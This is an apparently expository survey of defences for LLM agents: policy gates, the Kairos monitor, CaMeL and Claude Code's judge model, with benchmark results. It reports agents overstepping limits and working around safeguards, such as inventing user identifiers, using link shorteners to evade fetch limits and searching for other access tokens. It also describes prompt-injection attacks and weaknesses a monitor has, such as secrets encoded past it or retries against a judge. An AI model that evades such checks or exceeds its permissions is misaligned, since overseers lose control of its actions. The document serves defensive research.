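| VeriGuard | A model, from a person's written request | Automatic tests and a mathematical proof | A model that reads the agent's text |

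*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For the family rule, the trigger is a proposed transfer, the check is a function that tests whether the recipient is a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The rule is short and easy to review, but its result depends on the function and on whatever list of relatives the function consults. A reviewer who reads only the rule would miss a mistake in either.

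The rules and functions that OpenAI's o1 wrote stopped 87.26 percent of risky cases for a coding agent. They prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while human-written rules prevented them in all eight. For a household robot, Wang and colleagues report that o1's rules stopped 95.56 percent of risky cases, but they give recall, which should measure the same thing, as 70.96 percent.

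In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. The rules refer to a fixed set of facts, each with a limited number of possible values. ActGov computes some facts directly, such as whether the task's permissions include a tool. For others, such as where an argument came from, a model reads text and chooses a label. ActGov can combine both kinds of fact with "and", "or" and "not".

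Because the number of possible values is finite, a solver can check the whole policy in advance. For each safety requirement *S*, it searches for a set of facts *r* and a verdict *v* that satisfy

*D*(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*S*(*r*, *v*)

Here *D* means that the facts are valid, *P* that the policy gives verdict *v* for them, and ¬*S* that this verdict breaks the requirement. If the solver finds no such case, the policy meets the requirement for every possible combination of facts. But the solver doesn't check whether the model assigns the right labels at run time, and it checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

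Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from third parties and ignore others. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, 8.6 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.7 percent with ActGov and 1.4 percent with Progent. The agent completed 76.7 percent of unattacked tasks without a defence, 60.0 percent with ActGov and 21.7 percent with Progent. On AgentDojo, the same agent completed more tasks with Progent (81.6 percent) than with ActGov (75.5 percent).

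The comparison gave ActGov an advantage, because its rules had been refined with human review on half of each benchmark's attack cases. The rules did not transfer well between benchmarks. The agent completed only 10.0 percent of AgentDyn's tasks under rules from AgentDojo, and 22.4 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under rules from AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either case, largely because the policies refused so much. A company would probably have to revise such a policy before adding new tools or new kinds of task.

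*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses formal proof to check policy code. A person describes a rule in ordinary language, and a model writes a policy function and formal conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the person about ambiguities, runs automatic tests and then uses a program verifier to try to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

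The proof covers the function but not the values it receives, which another model call fills in at run time after reading the agent's text. The proof also can't show that the formal conditions express what the person meant. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm this. In their step-by-step test, the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before they added the proof, so the test can't show how much protection the proof adds.

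### Four gates for an airline's agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a much simpler approach on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings. The agent has to follow a written airline policy, but the tools don't enforce the whole policy. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it.

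When the agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78 percent of its failures were silent, meaning the database ended up in the wrong state but no tool reported an error. Retrying is a poor remedy for these failures because the operator cannot tell which runs to repeat.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short programs. Each reads the proposed call and the current data but changes nothing itself:

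- The cancellation gate checks the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments to decide whether the airline may cancel a booking.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks a change to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

With all four gates, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 50 tasks with five runs each. A replication with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. Most of the original gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call, where the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The rise on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

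With the stronger model gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. This is weaker evidence because Reddy and colleagues did not replicate it and the uncertainty range for the gain extended almost to zero. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, which shows that the stronger model still proposed forbidden changes.

The gates varied widely in precision, the share of their refusals that were right. Reddy and colleagues calculated it by comparing refused calls with the benchmark's correct solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were right, as were all of the passenger gate's, though it made only nine. The reading gate's refusals were right 78 percent of the time. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, or 5 percent, were right, and the other 40 blocked changes that the correct solution required.

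They also removed gates one at a time from a set of five that included one extra candidate. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose slightly when they removed any of the others, even the passenger gate. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a correct refusal doesn't help complete a task if the agent can't find a permitted alternative. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs.

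The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while no version without them succeeded more than once in 16. The gate relied on the booking record, so the customer's story did not affect whether it allowed the cancellation.

Gates added little where the tools already checked their own rules. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with gates. The drop could be chance, but a bug in one gate also blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, a gate that checked whether calls were valid refused nothing in 200 cases. A company that controls the tool can put the rule in the tool and avoid maintaining two versions.

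The airline result has other limits. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had when writing the gates, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. They also didn't test whether a stronger written reminder of the four rules would have helped as much. Each refusal came with a reason, and some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the block itself.

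### Common authoring errors

If the default is to refuse calls, a missing rule blocks harmless ones. Podala Narasimha's sample policy refuses anything it doesn't mention, and it has no rule for restarting a service outside production. So the gate would refuse a harmless restart in development, although the paper's table of permissions lets the agent do this without approval. If the default is to allow calls, a missing rule lets harmful ones through. For example, when o1 wrote AgentSpec rules to protect important configuration files, some covered only the files named in its examples. Another rule set a speed limit for bad weather but applied it only to the fast lane.

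Rules can also be too broad. One of Sigdel and Baral's sample rules allows access to a file if its path starts with the name of the workspace. If the gate compares only the text and the workspace is called `repo`, the rule also allows `repo-private/keys`, which is in a different folder. An overly broad ban blocks useful work. For example, o1 turned a requirement not to pour liquids in unsafe ways into a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Wang and colleagues' own version of the rule listed the objects that may safely get wet.

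Even a correct rule can give the wrong verdict if it is applied to a false fact. VeriGuard's instructions to its model include a sample request to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson". The sample answer gives Dona's address as "dona@example.com", which does not appear in the request. If she worked elsewhere, a rule against emailing people outside the company would approve the message because of the invented address. A false fact can also block a proper action. One of Sapien's policies required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the gate refused the booking.

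When a rule contains a vague term, someone else has to decide what it means. If the furniture shop tells its agent to give "appropriate" refunds, a program can't test whether a refund is appropriate. VeriGuard asks a person what such a term means if one is available. Otherwise, it adopts the interpretation that seems most plausible in context, and the proof applies to that interpretation. Sapien can ask a second model a narrow question, but Tiffany and colleagues note that a vague request still produces a broad policy that might permit harmful calls.

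The shop could replace "appropriate" with conditions it can check against its records. It might allow a full refund if the carrier's record shows that the item never arrived, and a 20 percent refund if the warehouse's inspection record lists a scratch. Staff would decide the cases that fit neither condition.

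## Deciding doubtful cases and handling refusals

The furniture shop's staff could decide the few refunds that fit no rule. A coding agent that works for hundreds of steps produces many more doubtful cases, and an action alone often doesn't show whether it is ordinary work or the first step of an attack. *Kairos* gives the example of a pre-commit hook, a script that git runs before it records a set of changes. Many projects use hooks to check code, and their setup guides explain how to install them. An attacker who can edit such a guide could supply a hook that steals keys.

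A gate that can only allow or refuse has to decide when the agent writes the script. If it refuses hooks that come from outside text, it breaks legitimate setups. If it allows them, the attacker's script stays in the project even if a later check stops the theft. Holding the write for a person to review avoids both errors but makes the agent wait. The Kairos system instead holds the write while the agent continues, so the decision can be made later with more evidence.

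### How Kairos holds an action

Kairos runs an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine and places its monitor on the host. The agent can affect the outside world only through a shared working folder, the network and the terminal that connects it to the user. Tool calls and scripts the agent wrote both reach the monitor as file operations or network requests.

The monitor releases, refuses or defers each effect. How it handles a deferred effect depends on what the agent needs next:

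- It applies file changes to a copy of the folder that only the agent can access, and later merges or discards them.
- It keeps a request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a message, at a network proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It can't hold a request for information while the agent continues, because the agent needs the real answer. The decision has to come before the request goes out.

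Edit automata have the same difficulty with actions whose results the program needs at once.

In the paper's example, Alice's agent is setting up a repository, and Eve controls the guide it reads:

1. The agent writes the hook from Eve's guide. No rule forbids this, but the script came from an untrusted source, so the monitor defers the write. The hook now exists only in the agent's copy of the folder.
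2. The agent carries on as if the hook were installed. When it commits its changes, git runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send out Alice's private key. The policy refuses the request, so the key never leaves the virtual machine.
4. An outside decision-maker receives the record of these events and refuses the hook. The monitor discards it and notifies the agent.

If the hook had only tidied the code, the decision-maker could have released it into Alice's real folder. But the method works only if the harm appears before the task ends, because the monitor has to settle all held changes by then. If a hook did nothing until the following week, the decision-maker would have to judge it from little more than its text.

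### Policy first, then an outside decision

Whoever deploys Kairos writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor applies the policy in a fixed order:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, such as deleting a repository's history, the monitor refuses it.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that steer the effect come from a trusted source. These include the recipient, the destination and any command to run. The text of a message doesn't have to be trusted, since a summary of an email will naturally contain material from the email.
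3. It then checks whether the destination may receive the data.

The monitor releases the effect if both checks succeed and otherwise defers it to the outside decision-maker, which can be a person, another policy program or an AI model. The decision-maker receives the user's task, the policy, the trace and the untrusted content behind the held effect. It can release deferred effects but not refused ones, so an attacker who fools it still can't get it to release an effect that a rule forbids.

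When a language model makes the decision, Kairos describes where each value came from, for instance "supplied by a file, not by the user's message". It avoids the label "untrusted" because language models tend to read it as a verdict.

### Tracking where values came from

Provenance is the record of which source a value in an action came from. Kairos cannot follow a value through the model, so it compares what goes into the virtual machine with what comes out. Let *T*ᵢ be the set of values that the agent has received from trusted sources by step *i*. When a trusted source delivers a value *v*ᵢ, the monitor adds it:

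*T*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ {*v*ᵢ}

A value *x* in an outgoing effect counts as trusted if *T* contains some *t* for which

norm(*x*) = norm(*t*)

where norm converts letters to lower case and removes spaces. An account number therefore still matches if the agent drops the spaces, but "1,200" does not match "1200". Nothing the agent writes can enter *T* directly, so it can't make a value trusted by repeating it. A file that the agent writes also inherits the labels of everything the agent had read before, which prevents it from laundering a value by saving it and reading it back.

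For sensitive data, the monitor searches the whole effect for any piece of the protected content, such as a key inside a web address. This matching is deliberately looser than the matching for trusted values, because a secret the monitor fails to recognize may leak, while an unrecognized trusted value only leads to an extra decision.

Matching has three weaknesses. If an attacker's value is identical to a trusted one, the monitor treats it as trusted. If the agent encodes a secret, the monitor no longer recognizes it. And if a file is sensitive only because of its location, the agent removes the protection by moving the contents elsewhere before reading them.

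### What holds for any agent

*Kairos* distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement guarantees that no effect leaves the agent's environment unless the monitor releases it. Authorization is the decision about which effects to release.

Confinement holds whatever the agent does, whether the cause is a planted instruction, a hidden flaw in the model or a simple mistake. It requires that the virtual machine has no exit except through the monitor, and that the host and monitor work correctly. The monitor lets through all traffic to the model's provider, so the provider must not be cooperating with the attacker. The guarantee doesn't cover escapes from the virtual machine, hidden signals in permitted behaviour, or harm from what the agent tells its user.

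Authorization has no such guarantee, because it depends on the policy, the decision-maker and the assumption that the agent doesn't disguise where values came from. That assumption is plausible for an agent that follows a planted instruction, since it will often copy the attacker's address or the stolen key unchanged. But a hostile model could encode the key and send it to a destination that the policy trusts. The monitor would be able to block that request but might not identify it as a violation.

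### Results on AgentDojo

Kairos tests its authorization mainly on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work. In 629 further cases, a message or document that the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The benchmark also records whether the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

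Kairos used GPT-4.1 as its decision-maker for all three agent models. The table also includes CaMeL, a system that writes its whole plan before reading untrusted text, and Progent, the policy system from the previous section. All figures are percentages.

| Agent model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
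| GPT-4.1 | Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 28.3 | 87.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kairos | 1.3 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Progent | 5.4 | 82.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | CaMeL | 0.4 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 32.3 | 29.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Kairos | 2.4 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Progent | 8.0 | 31.8 | 32.0 |
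| Llama-3.3-70B | CaMeL | 0.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

Kairos stopped most attacks with little or no reduction in the ordinary tasks completed. The small differences in task completion without attacks could be chance, because the researchers ran each configuration only once. Progent let through 11.5 percent of attacks in this test with GPT-4.1, but only 1.0 percent in its developers' own test with GPT-4o, so such figures depend heavily on the models and the setup.

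When there was no attack, the policy released 83 percent of effects directly, and the decision-maker released all but one of the rest. Under attack, the decision-maker refused more than half of the effects that reached it. In strict mode, where the monitor refuses everything the policy would defer, about as many attacks succeeded, but the GPT-4.1 agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks.

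The strict test removed the decision-maker as well as the step that holds effects, so it cannot show how much holding contributed. Asking GPT-4.1 for an immediate verdict might have recovered much of the lost work. The researchers also note that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of individually legitimate steps. The case that motivates the design, a harmless-looking hook that later steals a key, therefore remains largely untested.

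AgentDojo's tools are simulated too, so there was no virtual machine boundary to guard. An adapter turned each tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policy specified which argument held the destination and whether the tool's effects were reversible. A deployed monitor would receive only file operations and network requests, which carry less meaning, so it would probably have to defer more often.

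### Adaptive attacks and open-ended tasks

In a harder test called AutoDojo, an AI model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. The attacking model learned only whether each attempt had worked. A skilled attacker would also know the policy and how the decision-maker works, so *Kairos* treats 8.8 percent as a lower bound on such an attacker's success rate.

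The attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The account number comes from the file, so the monitor defers the payment. The decision-maker should normally release it, since the user asked for it. But if an attacker has changed the account number, the record of its source looks the same. The gate would detect the change if somebody had given it a list of the company's known suppliers.

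Holding actions can make open-ended tasks harder to complete. On AgentDyn, where an agent discovers what it has to do as it works, Kairos reduced the rate of successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 percent. Without attacks, the agent completed 51.7 percent of tasks with Kairos, close to the 53.3 percent that the AgentDyn paper reported for the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1 percent with Kairos, compared with 55.5 percent undefended. Later steps often depended on an effect that the monitor was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their success, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent.

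Long tasks also produce repeated decisions, because when the decision-maker releases an effect, it approves only that effect, and the value inside it stays untrusted. If an agent writes to the same unfamiliar address five times, the monitor may defer all five messages. Approving the address for the rest of the task would save work but would let later messages carry data that nobody considered at the first approval.

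### CaMeL and plans made in advance

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, avoids many doubtful cases by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

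For a request to tell Bob about a meeting, the program might be:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already written. But a false message about Bob's address could change the value of `address`. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these records and allows or denies the call. A rule that messages may go only to addresses from trusted sources would block this call, even if Bob's address were correct.

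The protection covers only the arguments that the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an email example in which the policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted email. It proves that the untrusted text can't influence the subject or body of any message that passes the check, though the text could still change who receives the message.

CaMeL can track values more precisely than Kairos because its interpreter carries out every step of the program. But a company has to replace its agent's harness to use CaMeL, whereas Kairos works with an agent it can't inspect. In its developers' own tests, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary agent. Kairos increased total token use by 17.7 percent without attacks and 33.6 percent under attack.

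CaMeL let through almost no attacks on AgentDojo but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks with each agent model. The test's design partly explains the low completion rate. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL can ask for confirmation when a data flow violates its policy, but the AgentDojo runs had no people to ask, so every blocked action stayed blocked. The researchers left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn comparison because it has to finalize its program before the task begins. For example, CaMeL could not carry out the emailed to-do list in Progent's example, because its program would have to contain the list's steps before anyone had read them.

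A fixed program can be checked as a whole before it runs, which an ordinary gate can't do. CaMeL, however, normally finds a violation only when it reaches the forbidden call. Suppose a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with approval, and its plan omits the approval step. CaMeL would analyse the alert, perhaps at length, and fail only when it tried to disconnect the computer. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole plan first and reports to the planning model which path breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan.

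The extension can also check rules about what must eventually happen, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. A gate that checks one action at a time can't fully enforce such a rule, but a checker can examine every path through a finished program. The checker treats the number of times a loop runs as unknown, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't guarantee that each call will succeed when the program runs.

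A program can leak information through which steps it takes, even if no secret appears in an argument. For example, it might contact an outside website only when a private file mentions a merger. *PolicySniff* notes that CaMeL's developers considered this kind of leak and added a strict mode, which tracks how private values influence the choice of steps.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

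A refusal also affects what the agent does next. When Kairos discards a held change, the agent still remembers the stand-in result, so it might tell the user that it sent a message that never left the proxy. To prevent this, Kairos sends the agent a notice listing the effects that did not happen, with instructions to continue the rest of the task and to retry an effect only if the user's task explicitly requires it.

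Such a notice can stop an attack and also help the agent complete the user's task. An undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons what the user asked for. With GPT-4.1, task completion under attack rose from 59.8 percent without a defence to 69.5 percent with Kairos, and the researchers attribute some of this gain to the notice. In ActPlane's test, described earlier, agents also complied far more often when the refusal stated the rule and an alternative.

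A gate can go further and name a permitted action, as the kettle shop's gate did when it listed $50 as the amount still refundable. Evidence for this approach comes from a related method, Agent-C, which steers the model to a compliant tool call while the model is still generating it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that with Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. A separate gate acts only after the model has finished the call, so its suggestion helps only if the agent uses it.

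Details about a refusal that help the agent may also help an attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses an agent that, like CaMeL, has separate planning and reading models. The agent has access to private notes and a public email. An attacker who can read refused requests with their arguments learns about the notes whenever the reading model's answer depends on them. An attacker who can read only the name of the refused tool learns nothing about the notes from the refusal.

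A company can give the agent a full explanation and keep the blocked call's arguments in a private log, while naming only the tool in any error message that outsiders can read. The explanation needs some care, however. If it includes the fact that a payment was blocked because the recipient is under investigation, the agent might tell the recipient.

### What agents do after a refusal

Agents rarely stop when a control blocks them. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest of three policies, the operating system limited which websites an agent could reach, which folders it could change and which privileges it had. Seven tasks became impossible under this policy. On the other 82, the outcomes changed as follows:

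| Outcome | Without restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Almost all the extra failures came from agents that kept working until time ran out or submitted a wrong solution. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked requests, compared with 1.4 blocked attempts in runs that hit a privilege limit. Over all 89 tasks, the average cost per task rose by 16.0 to 167.3 percent, depending on the agent.

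To find out what the money was spent on, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times with and without the policy on each of two tasks. The policy roughly tripled the median cost on both. After reading the restricted runs, they attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data.

These workarounds stayed within the enforced limits. In one statistics task, agents could not reach the usual download site for a software package, so they tried other sites until they found it in a repository that the policy allowed. The policy succeeded if it was meant to keep agents away from unknown servers, but failed if it was meant to keep the package off the machine. The agents received only ordinary system errors, with no statement of the policy. Retrying is sensible when a refusal looks like a fault, so agents may persist less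 if they receive an explanation.

Agents in customer-service tasks have also found unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which the checks blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and others found a different forbidden action after the first was blocked. Dantas and colleagues stress that the result rests on one study. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates raised task success on a related benchmark, so refusals can also help an agent reach the right answer.

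Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside simulations. The company's models worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The report describes selected incidents and gives no rate, so it doesn't establish how often such behaviour happens.

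The link-shortening cases also suggest that a gate should follow each redirect and check the final destination, because a check on the text of a web address may approve a short link regardless of where it leads. More generally, a rule against an effect is harder to evade than a rule against one route to it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, which closes many routes at once.

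### Limits on repeated attempts

Repeated attempts matter most when the gate's verdict can vary. That is rarely a problem with fixed rules, but a judge model may approve a reworded version of a call that it refused earlier. If each version has an independent probability *m* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a judge misses 5 percent of prohibited actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 14 percent chance of getting at least one through in three attempts and a 40 percent chance in ten. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a judge that blocks one version of an action will probably block a similar one, which lowers the agent's chances. They could also be higher than these figures if the agent learns from each refusal.

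A limit on retries reduces this risk, and Claude Code has such limits. The limit should apply to all attempts at the same effect, because an agent can change an argument or switch tools without ever repeating an identical call. For the shop's refund tool, the gate could count refusals per order and pass the order to staff after the third. A corrected proposal, such as the agent's $50 refund for the kettle, should still go through.

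Some attempted actions are serious enough to justify ending the task at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task over every wrong refund amount would waste a lot of useful work, so a policy needs to specify which refusals end a task and which allow the agent to continue.

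### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the order records or receive an unreadable answer from a judge model. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets actions through without a check, while one that fails closed blocks them until somebody repairs the gate.

Kairos fails closed, meaning that its monitor treats a failed model call or an answer it can't interpret as a refusal. Such a failure can block useful work but can't release anything. Lambert's assistant also fails closed when the user doesn't respond. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested fail open, which keeps the service running but removes the protection without the customer noticing.

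Failing open is especially risky if an attacker can cause the failure. Suppose a very long customer name crashes the shop's gate. If the gate fails open, anyone who discovers this can get a forbidden refund by entering such a name. If it fails closed, the attacker can only stop refunds, which is still a problem, but the shop doesn't lose money on each attempt.

Refusing everything is not always safe, however. A system that controls equipment, such as the hot-water tank, needs a separate fallback that moves the equipment to a safe state. An office agent can usually keep reading public documents while its gate is down, as long as it postpones payments, deletions and outgoing messages, including web searches.

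A gate that never started may be harder to notice than one that crashes, since the agent appears to work normally. Toyoda and colleagues guarded against this with tests before each run. Davidovich and colleagues did too, and they also tested ways of getting around the limits. If a required test failed, they discarded the attempt and started again in a fresh environment. A company could run the same tests whenever an agent starts and give it working credentials only after the gate has refused a forbidden action.

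## Using a second model to judge actions

Fixed rules check facts about an action, such as its amount, its target or what came before it, but some decisions depend on what the user meant to permit. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those that match a pattern and proposes to delete them. The command would be right if she had asked the agent to delete those shared branches, but it would destroy her colleagues' work if she meant only the copies on her laptop. A fixed rule can refuse or allow all such deletions, but it can't distinguish the two requests, because people can phrase each in countless ways.

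A judge model can read the request and compare it with the action. The branch example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal incident log. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. In a third, similar to PocketOS's, an agent got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In all three, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized.

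Whoever writes a fixed rule can work out in advance what it will refuse, but a judge's decisions are statistical. A judge has a miss rate and a false-block rate, and it may decide the same case differently on two occasions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's version "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems.

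### Approval fatigue

The alternative is to ask the user, who knows best what she authorized. Claude Code originally did this before most commands and file changes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, since most commands are harmless.

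Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. For 5 percent of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43 percent it covered a language interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

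A judge model therefore often replaces either a person who approves actions without checking them or no check at all. It can improve on both and still be worse than a careful reviewer.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends an action to a judge model only if simpler checks haven't already settled it. Fixed rules that forbid an action, or require a prompt for it, apply first. The remaining actions pass through three tiers:

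1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with commands that the user has approved in advance. It suspends very broad approvals, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.
2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude Code allows these without a judge, since developers can review and reverse them with version control.
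3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer go to the judge, which in March was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The judge model works in two stages. It first acts as a fast filter, producing a single yes-or-no token under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it for blocking, the same model takes the same input again and reasons step by step before giving the final verdict. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

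The judge's instructions contain more than twenty default rules about what to block, including mass deletion, disabled logging and the use of credentials that the agent went looking for. The judge is also instructed to assess what a command would do rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the judge has to assess the script's contents.

Most of the default rules don't apply when the user has asked for the action, but Anthropic's current documentation is strict about what counts as asking. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. Sending secrets or private code outside belongs to a stricter class of actions, which the judge should refuse even when the user asks for them.

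Even the strict class is prose that a model interprets, so Anthropic recommends fixed rules for actions that must never run. But fixed rules can also miss actions. A rule that matches commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match the same operation written as `git -C folder push`. That command would still go to the judge, which can recognize it as a push.

When the judge refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. If the judge returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

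### What the judge does not read

Anthropic shows the judge the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, where developers write instructions for the agent. It withholds the agent's messages and the results of the tool calls.

The agent's messages could mislead the judge. An agent trying to finish a task may write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a judge that reads this might accept it. Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results, which the judge doesn't read. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to some address, the judge can still refuse, because it sees the command to send the file and a user request that never mentioned sending it.

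Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs on a set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. The judge did worse when it also read the agent's messages and tool results, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's account more influence. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

A judge that doesn't see tool results can't always determine where the details of an action came from. Suppose the agent proposes to stop a job called abc123, which the user never named. The agent may have found that name in a list of the user's own jobs, or it may have invented it. The judge can't distinguish these cases, because the list would be a tool result. A gate with the provenance records that *Kairos* describes could distinguish them. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the judge resistant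 to planted instructions.

The separation is also incomplete, because the CLAUDE.md file usually sits in the project folder, and someone who can edit it may be able to influence both the agent and the judge. A planted instruction can still redirect the agent even if the judge never reads it, so a separate probe scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take control.

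### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, invented data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
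| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage lowers false blocks and raises misses because it reviews only what the filter flagged. It can release an action but can't catch one that the filter let through. Let *m*₁ and *f*₁ be the filter's miss and false-block rates. If the reasoning stage releases a share *r* of the dangerous actions it reviews and keeps blocking a share *k* of the acceptable ones, the final rates are

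*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*r*

*f* = *f*₁*k*

Anthropic's figures for real actions give an *r* of about 0.11 and a *k* of about 0.05. The reasoning stage therefore released about 11% of the dangerous actions and about 95% of the acceptable actions that the filter had caught.

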